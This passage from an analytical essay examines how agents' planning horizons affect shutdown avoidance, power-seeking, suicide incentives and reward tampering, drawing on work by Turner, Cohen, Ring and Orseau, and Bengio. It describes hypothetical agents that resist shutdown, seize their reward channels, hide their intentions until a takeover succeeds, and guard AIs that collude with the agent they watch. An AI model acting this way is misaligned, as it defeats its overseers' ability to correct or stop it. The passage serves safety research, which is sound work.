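| 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.941 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.748 | 0.985 | 0.59 | 24.75 |
| 0.999 | 0.750 | 0.990 | 0.73 | 250 |

When the options are one step away, the probability has almost reached its maximum at an effective horizon of ten steps, but the average advantage keeps growing in proportion to the horizon. Agents with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.999 can therefore look nearly identical in a count of reward functions, although the second would give up about a hundred times as much to stay on. When the options are 100 steps away, the count also depends strongly on the horizon.

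Under some reward functions, a longer horizon makes staying on less attractive. Raising γ shifts weight from the first step's reward, y, to the best later option's reward, M, so it favours staying on only if M is greater than y. With three later options, M is less than y in one case out of four. If y = 0.9, M = 0.5 and the reward for shutdown is x = 0.7, the agent stays on when γ is below 0.5 and prefers shutdown when γ is above it.

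The eight-state example also has three states besides shutdown where the agent can stay forever. Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown in this example is average-optimal for at least half of the permutations of every reward function. Turner and Tadepalli later raised the bound to at least three-quarters, which agrees with the probability of 0.75 at γ = 1. They showed more generally that if the larger set of outcomes contains n separate copies of the smaller one, the larger set is at least as good for at least n/(n+1) of the permutations. They suggest that in the full game of Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death average-optimal. These figures, too, are for agents that do not discount.

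### Why long horizons raise the stakes of irreversible choices

Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues shows that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. That limit is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999. An agent in the worse state can move to the better one and lose at most one step's reward, which is a smaller share of the total when the horizon is longer. The same reasoning limits the difference between states k steps apart in both directions to 1 − γᵏ. For ten steps, that is about 0.65 at γ = 0.9, 0.10 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999.

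Shutdown is different because the agent cannot come back. Under the uniform rewards above, the gap in POWER between a right-hand state and the shutdown state is 1/6 at every γ. In total reward, this gap is worth 1.5 steps of maximum reward at γ = 0.9, 16.5 at γ = 0.99 and 166.5 at γ = 0.999. The loss from being in the worse of two connected states never exceeds one step's reward. A far-sighted agent therefore has little reason to care which state it is in now, as long as it can move, but strong reasons to care about choices that permanently remove its best options. These include choices that lead to its own destruction or the loss of equipment it can't replace.

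POWER also depends on the discount factor. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows that at γ = 0, when rewards are independent and identically distributed and actions have deterministic outcomes, an agent gains the most POWER by moving to the state with the most immediate successors. In one of the thesis's examples, an agent can go up, go down or stay. Going down gains the most POWER when γ is near 0, but going up gains more than going down when γ is near 1. An agent with γ = 0 doesn't benefit from gaining POWER, because it values only the immediate reward and the extra options affect only later rewards.

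Turner proves that at γ = 1, no action can be expected to increase the agent's POWER, and staying put, where possible, preserves POWER as well as any other action. This is awkward for the conjecture about resources. If an agent is certain to be able to earn a fortune later, its POWER at γ = 1 already includes everything the fortune would let it do, so earning it adds nothing, though losing the opportunity to earn it could lower POWER. An agent with γ slightly below 1 does gain POWER by collecting resources sooner. This doesn't settle whether it would tend to do so at other agents' expense, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal account of when POWER-seeking disempowers others.

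### From counting reward functions to predicting one

Designers give an agent a particular reward function, not a random permutation of one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad considers an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most permutations of these values would favour staying on, but the agent maximizes its own values, so it prefers shutdown. The permutations would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares the agent to a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Having many other crimes available increases the number of permutations of the person's preferences that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

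Thorstad's *Dreamland* example shows how much the count of reward functions depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. It replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If we accept this, we have an easy way to get agents to withdraw into harmless activity. Objecting that a sensible agent would value all these states about equally means giving up the assumption that made a single shutdown state look unattractive.

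Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that their count gives every permutation equal weight, while designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find a permutation that does not reward harmful power-seeking. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, interprets the count more clearly, as describing the beliefs of someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals. Such a person has no reason to expect the agent to value one outcome over another, so they treat every permutation as equally likely. On that reading, power is a useful goal by default. But Tarsney also proves that no such measure of power can rank all of an agent's options, so in many situations this default has no predictive value without information about the agent's goals. It is more predictive when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute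 power.

This defends the theorems as a starting point for someone who has no other information. Dreamland remains a problem for this defense, because ignorance about goals does not determine how to divide the world into outcomes. Someone who knows the reward function does better to calculate directly. In the staying-on example, they would check whether (1−γ)y + γM exceeds x, which requires no vote and still shows how the answer depends on γ.

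Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking power from people. An agent with more POWER can better achieve its goals, which might be to help people or save whales. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options because it would have fewer others to interact with. The theorems do not contradict either point, since their environments contain no other agents with their own interests.

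### Trained policies and unlimited environments

The original theorems describe optimal policies, which training rarely produces. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with *retargetability*. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it would choose the first set, some permutation of its parameters makes it choose the second. They prove that this is enough for most permutations of the parameters to favor the second set, as in the original theorems. Agents that choose better outcomes with higher probability, or settle for any outcome above a threshold, are retargetable when the second set is larger in the sense the proof requires.

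Whether an agent is retargetable also depends on how capable it is. A basic deep learning agent that cannot leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge will stay there whatever reward its designers attach to the items outside, so it is not retargetable, while an algorithm that explores the whole level is. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable and so more likely to produce power-seeking agents.

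The same retargetability tendencies hold for an agent that minimizes expected utility and for one that picks an outcome at random. A random picker usually ends up in the larger set because that set contains more outcomes, but it has no incentive to be there, and its behaviour does not depend on any horizon. Retargetability therefore supports predictions about what agents will do more than claims about their instrumental incentives. The original objection has little force anyway for agents that are optimal by definition.

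Universal agents such as AIXI pose a harder problem because they do not operate in finite, fully observed environments. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalize to partially observed environments but do not prove it. Turner and Tadepalli's central theorem does not assume a finite environment, but they report that they do not see how to apply it to partially observed environments with infinitely many states. Tarsney replaces the Markov framework with finite decision trees and arbitrary preferences over final outcomes. This version has no discount factor, so it cannot be used to determine how horizon length affects incentives.

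If we fit AIXI into the Markov framework by treating its entire history as the state, the results about settling down and about reversible moves do not apply, because a history only gets longer and the agent can never stay in a state or return to one. Permuting rewards also makes little sense, since each reward is part of the history. AIXI would not give all permutations equal weight either, because it favours short programs and a random reshuffling of rewards across many states usually takes a long program to describe. For the same reason, the reward after shutdown cannot be a random number x, as it was in the staying-on example. Its value depends on what AIXI's world-models predict after shutdown and on how the agent's definition treats a history that stops.

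## Survival, death and risk-taking in universal agents

AIXI has no variable for being alive, but its beliefs allow for a history that stops. Some of the programs in its mixture print percepts for a while and then compute forever without printing another. These programs stay in the mixture because no algorithm can identify all of them. Doing so would solve the halting problem (determining whether any given program ever finishes). If programs that will print no more percepts hold 3% of the weight at some step, the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to 97%.

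*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing 3% of probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. In this theory, an agent is a rule for choosing an action after each percept, so if the next percept never comes, the agent never acts again.

A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent can't leave, where it gets the same percept and the same reward forever. Martin and colleagues prove that missing probability is equivalent to a death state with a reward of zero, in that every policy has the same value either way. The expected total multiplies each reward by its probability, so a percept that never arrives contributes nothing, just like a reward of zero. Death's value of zero therefore follows from the formula and isn't a separate choice.

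### The sign of the reward

Adding a constant to every reward can change whether an agent seeks or avoids death, because the value of death stays at zero while the values of other outcomes shift. Without death, the constant normally makes no difference to an agent that runs forever, since all its plans gain equally. For an agent that knows its environment, Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting rewards from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0 therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

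These theorems hold at any horizon. Even an agent with γ = 0 avoids immediate death if its next reward would be positive, because it would lose that reward by dying. The horizon changes how much the agent will give up to avoid death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky one gives a reward of 2, but half the time the history ends before the reward arrives. The table gives the value of always choosing each action, first with these rewards and then with 3 subtracted from both.

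| Discount factor γ | Safe action, original rewards | Risky action, original rewards | Safe action, rewards minus 3 | Risky action, rewards minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | −4 | −0.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.82 | −20 | −0.91 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.98 | −200 | −0.99 |

With the original rewards, the agent is indifferent at γ = 0 and strongly prefers safety at γ = 0.99. For the agent to prefer the risky action, that action's reward would have to exceed 1 plus the effective horizon, a threshold of 2 at γ = 0 and 101 at γ = 0.99. After the subtraction, the risky action is better at every γ, and its advantage grows from 1.5 at γ = 0 to 199 at γ = 0.99. A longer horizon strengthens whichever preference the sign of the rewards creates.

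When rewards have mixed signs, changing the horizon can also reverse the agent's preference between life and death. Suppose an agent gets −1 for ten steps and then 1 forever, and can only end the run now. Carrying on is worth (2γ¹⁰ − 1)/(1−γ), so the agent chooses death if γ is below about 0.933 and life if γ is above it. If the first ten steps each give a reward of 1 and every later step gives −1, the agent chooses death when γ is above the same threshold and life when it is below. A longer horizon strengthens the preference for survival only if the later rewards are better than the reward for death.

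Other theories, including Thornley's, have the same dependence. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, study simulated agents that must find food before their energy runs out. One agent maximizes the variety of its future actions. Variety is never negative and death allows none, so the agent preserves its life without an explicit reward for survival. Another agent minimizes a penalty that accumulates over time, so the modeller must decide how large a penalty to assign to death. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote report that this choice governs how the agent balances exploration against caution.

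Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent designed to prefer death would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Its designers wouldn't have to specify a forbidden condition that it might circumvent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to die is a hard design problem. A long horizon makes both problems worse. At γ = 0.99, an agent that expects −1 per step would accept a one-time penalty of almost 100 to end its history, and it would have a strong reason to stop anyone from restarting it.

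### What an agent learns by surviving

AIXI doesn't know its true risk of death, and it can't learn it in the ordinary way. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that make the same predictions, except that one includes a 10% risk of death at every step and the other includes no risk. Its initial estimate of the risk is then 5%. Each step it survives multiplies the relative weight of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9. After 22 steps, that hypothesis has about a tenth of the weight of the safe one, and the estimate has fallen to 0.9%, even though the risk is still 10% if the dangerous hypothesis is true.

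Only the agent's own death could count as evidence that its environment is deadly, and the agent observes nothing after it dies. Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, even a risky one, AIXI's estimated risk of death along the path it actually follows goes to zero. AIXI becomes more confident that it was never in danger as it survives more danger.

AIXI's incentive to disable an off-switch can weaken as it survives and lowers its estimate of the shutdown risk. At γ = 0.99, removing a 1% shutdown risk per step is worth 50 steps of full reward, but only about one step if AIXI's estimate of that risk has fallen to 0.01%. Long survival can therefore offset much of the incentive that a long horizon adds.

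However, a threat that depends on the agent's behaviour remains credible as long as the agent avoids triggering it. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can either stay where it is or jump off a cliff. Because it never jumps, its experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that a jump would kill it and the hypothesis that it would survive. AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." Similarly, if humans would switch AIXI off only after a forbidden action, and it never takes one, its survival is not evidence that the threat was empty.

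AIXI may avoid the cliff indefinitely, but some agents designed for long-run success can't. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its performance eventually approaches the best possible in whatever environment it is in. To guarantee this, it must keep testing possibilities that look bad, in case one of them isn't. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, if the agent has no guarantee of near-maximal reward forever, it must "try everything" infinitely often, so that every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. Requiring excellent performance in the distant future can therefore lead an agent to destroy itself.

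### Does missing probability mean death?

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops printing may just have failed as a predictor. They offer an alternative reading in which the missing probability represents ignorance. The agent considers every way of distributing it over possible futures and evaluates each policy by the least favourable one, using the Choquet integral, a tool from imprecise probability theory.

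If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the two readings give the same values, because the worst possible future is zero reward forever, which is worth the same as death. They differ in the perilous environment, where the lowest reward is 1. At γ = 0.5, the safe policy is worth 2 on either reading. The risky policy is worth 4/3 if missing probability means death, but 8/3 if it means ignorance, since the agent then expects a reward of at least 1 at every step. Changing the reading from death to ignorance would therefore make the agent choose the risky policy over the safe one, even with the same beliefs.

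The ignorance reading also removes the preference for suicide. If every reward drops by 3, the rewards in the worst future drop by 3 too, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Wyeth and Hutter concede that nothing in this reading justifies assuming the worst. Another option is to ignore the silent programs and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add to 1, but then the agent has no estimate of its chance of dying.

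AIXI may also fail to connect the end of its percepts with damage to its computer. The programs in its mixture receive its actions as an outside input, so none of them represents a machine that computes those actions. Critics have therefore argued that a physical approximation of AIXI would be willing to drop an anvil on the computer running it. The essay *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* accepts that AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, but argues that a small modification might be enough. If outside tampering sometimes made the agent's actions differ from the ones it had chosen, it could learn that the environment affects whether its body carries out its choices. Unless it learns something like this, an agent that doesn't expect its percepts to stop when its computer breaks has no reason to protect the computer, however long its horizon.

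### Gambling with a budget

So far, death has been a feature of the environment, but in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, the agent's own losses cause it. The agent starts with a budget, and each reward adds to or subtracts from it. The run ends after T steps, or earlier if the budget reaches zero. The agent knows all the probabilities and maximizes its expected total reward, with no built-in preference for risk or safety.

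An agent with a limited budget can't lose more than it has, so with a budget of 10 it treats a loss of 100 as a loss of 10. This *limited liability* favours gambling. But if the budget runs out, the agent also loses all later rewards, which favours caution. Only the incentive for caution grows with the horizon.

The paper's running example is an assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. It has three options:

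- Asking for more detail always earns 1.
- A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 90% and −20 otherwise, for an average of 7.
- An extremely detailed answer earns 10 with probability 95% and −100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5.

With one step left and a budget of 10, the agent counts either loss as 10. The averages become 1, 8 and 9, so it gives the extreme answer, although the moderate one is better for the user.

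At low budgets, the optimal policy stops taking the risky action between T = 100 and T = 200. A rough calculation shows why the change comes so late. One successful extreme answer raises the budget as much as ten questions do. This saves nine steps, which are worth about 63 in reward once the budget allows moderate answers. But the extreme answer also has a 5% chance of losing all later reward, an expected loss of about 0.35 for each remaining step. The expected loss equals the gain when about 180 steps remain.

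The general result is a sufficient condition for choosing the action with the best chance of surviving the next step:

$$\beta\ge\frac{\varepsilon+\bar v-\underline v}{\bar v}$$

Here β is the safe action's advantage in survival probability, and ε is the immediate reward it gives up. v̄ and v̲ are the highest and lowest values of the agent's future across the budgets it might have if it survives. As the horizon grows, v̄ grows roughly in proportion. If an agent with a low budget can recover in a few steps, the difference between v̄ and v̲ grows much more slowly, so the right side shrinks towards zero and even a slight survival advantage is enough to satisfy the condition. Quick recovery is an assumption about the environment, and if low budgets remain dangerous for a long time, the condition may never hold.

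Near the end of the run, the bound for risk-seeking becomes the relevant one. With no future rewards left to protect and a small enough budget, the agent picks the action with the greatest upside and ignores the size of the possible losses. With a large enough budget, it picks the action with the best average. A budget equal to the number of remaining steps times the largest possible gain or loss is always enough, so the amount required falls as the end approaches.

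The clearest of the paper's numerical experiments uses two coins. The safe coin always pays 1, while the risky one wins or loses 10 with equal probability. Without limited liability, no one who maximizes expected reward would choose the risky coin, since its average is zero. Working backwards from the last round gives the expected final budget of an agent that starts with 1:

| Rounds | Risky coin first | Safe coin first |
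|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.875 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 |

With one round left, the agent risks a budget of 1 for an even chance of 11. With ten rounds left, an agent that lost the first flip would also lose the income from the other nine. A separate experiment with ten randomly generated actions, the best of which averaged 8.11, showed a similar pattern. At very short horizons the agent gained from limited liability, and at longer ones it accepted lower rewards for a better chance of survival.

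The paper also reports how five language models, all since superseded, responded to the coin game. With ten rounds, all five chose the safe coin first. With three rounds, the reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the risky coin, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash still chose the safe one. When told to answer quickly, the reasoning models also chose the safe coin. The paper presents these results as an illustration without statistical weight, and one transcript weakens them further. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the full loss of 10 and ignored limited liability. That calculation would favour the safe coin at any horizon, so the longer game does not explain the model's choice.

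### When the human looks further ahead than the agent

Suppose a human cares about all ten rounds of the coin game but delegates the play to an agent that maximizes only the next reward. The agent flips the risky coin first. Half the time, the game ends with nothing left. Otherwise the agent has 11, takes the safe coin from then on and finishes with 20. The average is 10, compared with a certain 11 from always taking the safe coin. If the human also has to pay the part of the loss that the budget couldn't cover, which is 9, the average drops to 5.5.

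The agent is indifferent to these losses because they fall after its horizon or exceed its budget. An agent with one step left has the same reason to risk things other than money, such as a customer's trust or a machine its owner needs next week, for a slightly better last reward. An agent with a fixed lifetime reaches this situation near the end, however long that lifetime was at first. An agent that runs in episodes can reach it repeatedly, unless its budget is large or its options are harmless.

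Raising the assistant's penalty for a disastrous answer from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing when its budget is 10, because either penalty would use up the whole budget. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* proves that a designer can instead steer the agent away from a harmful action by rewarding the outcomes of another action, provided the two actions share no possible outcomes. In the assistant's last step, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral reaction would be enough. But the assistant would then ask a question when the moderate answer would have served the user better on average.

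The designer could also lengthen the agent's horizon. The paper estimates that the number of steps that must be added to make a safer action optimal is roughly proportional to the agent's expected return divided by the safer action's survival advantage, so halving the advantage roughly doubles the extension. If the horizon is too long, the agent is more cautious than the user wants. For example, an assistant protecting a hundred future conversations asks a series of cautious questions when the user wants one good answer today. The longer horizon also strengthens the agent's incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

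## Why a long-horizon agent would intervene in its own reward

Rewards reach an agent through some physical process, such as a person typing scores, a sensor or a memory cell. An agent keeps receiving rewards while it stays on, and if it controlled this process, it could receive the maximum every time. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would have an incentive to take control of the process, even if its designers chose the right things to reward. The length of the agent's horizon affects some steps of this argument much more than others.

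### A box, a camera and two world-models

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that imagining such a box sets aside the problem of measuring what people want. If the agent still misbehaves, a badly chosen target can't be the reason.

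The agent has to work out what its rewards depend on. The *distal* model, as Cohen calls it, predicts that reward will equal the number on the box, which is far from the agent's own computation. The *proximal* model predicts that reward will equal the number the camera sees. Both models fit the agent's experience equally well as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

The agent can test the two models by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The distal model, in which reward is the number on the box, predicts 0.6. The proximal model, in which reward is the number the camera sees, predicts 1. The agent receives 1, and a universal agent then discards the distal model, as it does any program that contradicts its history. A distal model with an exception for sheets of paper would survive, but it is longer, and the agent could test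 it by interfering somewhere else. No such experiment would contradict the proximal model. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

From then on, the agent maximizes the number that reaches the camera. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. Asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans might damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce that risk a little further.

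The argument also works without a magic box. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter consider an agent that gets its reward from a keyboard in Oxford. On one world-model, reward is whatever number someone enters there, and on a more benign one it is how satisfied the operators are. In the magic-box example, testing the models by covering the camera takes only effort if the distal model is true. Testing them here by seizing the keyboard would annoy the operators and so bring little reward if the benign model is true.

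### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues state six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview. In plain words, they are:

1. The agent comes up with hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias against the proximal model.
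4. Testing the proximal model against the distal one costs little.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it secure control of its reward, which in practice probably means taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people who tried to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

Assumptions 1 to 4 imply that the agent will run the test and pursue the number itself. If assumptions 5 and 6 also hold, this becomes dangerous to everyone else.

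Whether Assumption 3 holds depends on what the agent does. Cohen expects it to fail for an agent that has only ever played chess. The hypothesis that winning brings reward is far simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on some planet simulates chess games and registers wins. Such an agent would spend no time on the second hypothesis and would struggle to test it through chess moves. An agent that works in the wider world has to model computers and cameras for other reasons, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

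One of the interviewers suggests holding up sheets of paper during training and signalling to the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees unless the signal is on, would still fit the agent's observations. In AIXI's mixture, 20 extra bits would cut a model's weight by a factor of about a million, so enough complications of this kind might make Assumption 3 fail. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether this approach is reasonable.

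Cohen and Hutter's 2020 design violates Assumption 2 instead. Their pessimistic agent judges each plan by the least favourable of its plausible world-models. The benign model predicts little reward for seizing the keyboard, so the agent never tries it. A long horizon alone is therefore not enough to produce tampering. Cohen's other proposal, to confine a short-horizon agent and its operator in a sealed room, targets Assumption 5.

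Cohen argues that Assumption 6 remains plausible even if other AI systems guard the agent, because guards that maximize their own long-run reward have the same incentives as the agent they watch. A very advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them forever, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument also depends on the horizon, because reward promised beyond a guard's horizon is worth nothing to it.

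### Which steps need a long horizon

Cohen agrees that a sufficiently myopic agent should not behave this way, citing Assumption 4. An experiment uses up a larger share of the time that such an agent cares about. The table shows this share for a ten-step experiment that earns no reward while it runs. The last column covers protection after a takeover, using Cohen's example of an agent that can cut its risk of losing maximal reward from one in a million to one in ten million. The values in that column assume that a loss would take all the agent's future reward at once.

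| Effective horizon | Share of the total weight that a ten-step test uses up | Value of cutting the risk, in steps of full reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 65% | 0.000009 |
| 100 steps | 10% | 0.00009 |
| 1,000 steps | 1% | 0.0009 |
| 1.1 million steps | 0.0009% | 1 |
| 1 billion steps | 0.000001% | 900 |

As the horizon grows, the reward lost to the test becomes minor long before the protection justifies giving up even one step's reward. At an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, ten steps without reward are a small loss, but the agent would give up less than a thousandth of one step's reward for the extra safety. The cut in risk raises the agent's chance of keeping everything by nine in ten million, so it is worth a full step's reward only at an effective horizon of about 1.1 million steps. That is 13 days if a step lasts a second, or about 3,000 years if it lasts a day. Cohen's agent wants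 maximal reward for the next million years, and over that period the same cut is worth almost eleven months of full reward.

Some tests are so quick that the horizon hardly matters. Suppose the agent can cover the camera in a single action, the box shows 0.6, and the agent gives the proximal model a 10% chance of being true. Holding up a 1 raises its expected next reward from 0.6 to 0.64, so even an agent with γ = 0 would do it. The horizon matters more for seizing the keyboard. If the operators normally give 0.6 and the benign model predicts a reward of 0 for seizing the keyboard, an agent with γ = 0 would seize it only if it gave the proximal model more than a 60% chance. A far-sighted agent could try it at a much lower probability, because it would use what it learned for the rest of its horizon.

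How much an agent would give up to reduce a threat also depends on the threat's timing. An agent with an effective horizon of ten years would give up nearly five minutes of full reward for Cohen's cut in risk if the danger were immediate, but only about three thousandths of a second if the same danger were spread evenly over a million years. It would therefore have a much stronger reason to guard against people who might unplug it this week than against comet impacts.

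However, these figures only limit what the agent would sacrifice, and after a successful takeover it may not have to sacrifice anything. It receives the maximum reward at every step whatever else it does, so it can devote all its actions to protection without losing any reward. Cohen notes that people feel it is bad to spend energy, but that it is unclear how to build this feeling into an agent that only maximizes reward. With any γ above zero, the agent still prefers slightly better protection. Only a true cut-off changes this, since an agent whose last counted reward arrives in an hour has no use for defences that start to matter in two. Cohen adds one limit for far-sighted agents, which is that doing anything unprecedented becomes a risk once the agent is almost certain of maximal reward forever.

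### Why not just change the memory cell?

The interviewers ask Cohen why the agent would take over the world when it could simply hack its own computer and set the memory cell that holds the reward to its maximum. Cohen answers that people would notice and shut the agent down, perhaps the next day, so the hack alone is a poor way to get maximal reward for a long time. The agent would also have to secure the computer.

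The answer works only if the next day counts. Suppose an agent earns r per step honestly, and crude tampering would earn it 1 per step for d steps before people shut it down for good. With geometric discounting, tampering is better when

$$\gamma^{d}<1-r$$

An agent that earns 0.5 and would have 20 steps before the shutdown does better by tampering at any γ below about 0.966, an effective horizon of 29 steps. A more far-sighted agent does better by behaving well, unless it can find a way to tamper that nobody can reverse. The prospect of shutdown therefore deters far-sighted agents from crude tampering but gives them a reason to plan tampering that can't be undone. It does little to restrain an agent with a short horizon, which also has little reason to protect its tampering from being reversed.

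Cohen's claim that anything short of a takeover would be a poor choice therefore applies to agents that plan over the long term. The claim also depends on people noticing the tampering and being able to respond.

Cohen thinks the argument also applies to an agent that maximizes average reward instead of total reward. Over a fixed period, the average is the total divided by a constant, so it ranks all plans in the same way. Over an unlimited future, using the average makes the agent more extreme, because one-time losses don't affect the long-run average. The agent would accept any finite loss of reward for the reduction in risk that Cohen describes. One interviewer wonders if the agent could improve its average by erasing its memory of low rewards. Cohen replies that no world-model consistent with the agent's past would predict more reward from doing so.

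### The delusion box

An older argument reaches a similar result without any uncertainty about what reward is. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a *delusion box*, a hypothetical device between the environment and the agent that can rewrite each observation before the agent receives it. The agent chooses the device's program. Since the reward is part of the observation, the agent can program the device to deliver a reward of 1 at every step.

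Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that it has such a device, and r̄ its expected reward per step without using it. Using the device is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most r̄ if the device exists, and at most 1 if it doesn't. Comparing the two, Ring and Orseau find that the agent will certainly use the device once

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects 0.5 per step needs to be at least two-thirds sure, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure. This condition doesn't depend on the horizon. Ring and Orseau's agent gives equal weight to each reward within a moving window, so a longer window multiplies the value of both options by the same number. The device also alters the next reward, so an agent that counts only that reward has the same reason to use it. However, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to know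 about the device. If finding it takes time, the horizon does matter.

Impatience can even make the device more attractive. Another of Ring and Orseau's agents seeks a goal that it can reach only once, and the value of reaching it halves with each step of delay. The device can fake the observations that count as success. If faking them takes three fewer steps than achieving the goal, the agent uses the device once it is more than 12.5% sure that the device works. If the value fell by only 1% per step, the agent would have to be 97% sure.

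*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, includes a small grid world with a similar incentive. One tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later reward is the largest whole number the program can safely handle, about 10^16. This reward is so large that even an agent with γ = 0.5, which would otherwise earn 1 per step, would gain from walking 50 steps to reach such a tile.

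In Ring and Orseau's last scenario, the environment can overwrite the agent's code. In one special case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that sets every reward to zero. An optimal agent uses the delusion box to get a reward of 1 for as long as its code is intact, so maximizing reward amounts to preserving the code. It needs to falsify only the reward, so it can still watch the world for threats. Its horizon determines how far ahead it protects itself, because maximizing reward and preserving the code cover the same period. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by arguments, not theorems, and expect agents that are still learning to eventually behave similarly.

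Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent, and only the knowledge-seeking one avoids constant use of the device. It does so despite the distant horizon they give it, because its objective favors observations it cannot predict, and a device that it programs itself provides none.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that good design can remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward, however capable the agent becomes. They distinguish tampering with the program that computes the reward from tampering with that program's inputs, such as a camera image. Designers can prevent the first kind by making the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function. By that standard, the agent would gain nothing from rewriting the function to give the maximum reward. AIXI in its standard form can't use this remedy,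 because it receives its rewards as numbers and has no reward function of its own. Everitt and colleagues also propose a remedy for input tampering, but Cohen objects that it requires designers to give the agent an accurate model of its environment, which nobody has for the real world.

### Tampering later as a reason to survive now

An agent that can't yet tamper safely may still plan to do it later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares such an agent to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish. Once the bear is grown and understands its strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. An AI system that understands how its rewards reach a computer's memory could likewise conclude that it only has to change that memory to get its reward.

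Bengio and colleagues argue that such an agent would wait until it had a workable plan for a takeover. In the meantime it would hide its intentions and acquire power, and it might earn ordinary rewards mainly to avoid suspicion. The possibility of tampering with its reward later would therefore make self-preservation a strong goal now.

How strong that goal is depends on the delay and the horizon. Suppose an agent earns r per step and expects to be able to tamper safely in k steps, after which it will earn 1 per step forever. Its prospects are then worth

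$$\frac{r+\gamma^k(1-r)}{1-\gamma}$$

With r = 0.5 and a delay of 100 steps, the prospect of tampering raises the value of survival by 0.003% at γ = 0.9, by 37% at γ = 0.99 and by 90% at γ = 0.999. An agent that earns positive rewards already has a reason to survive, and in this example the prospect of tampering strengthens it. The effect is far larger for an agent that earns very little. If r is only 0.01, the prospect of tampering makes survival about 37 times as valuable at γ = 0.99, but still adds less than 1% at γ = 0.9. These gains are proportional to the agent's chance of succeeding.

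The agent would also have to predict the benefits of intervening in its reward without ever having done so, since its operators presumably watched it closely during training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this requires an advanced understanding of computing and machine learning. They consider such understanding a realistic prospect because AI companies are trying to build systems that are good at AI research.

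### Do trained agents pursue reward?
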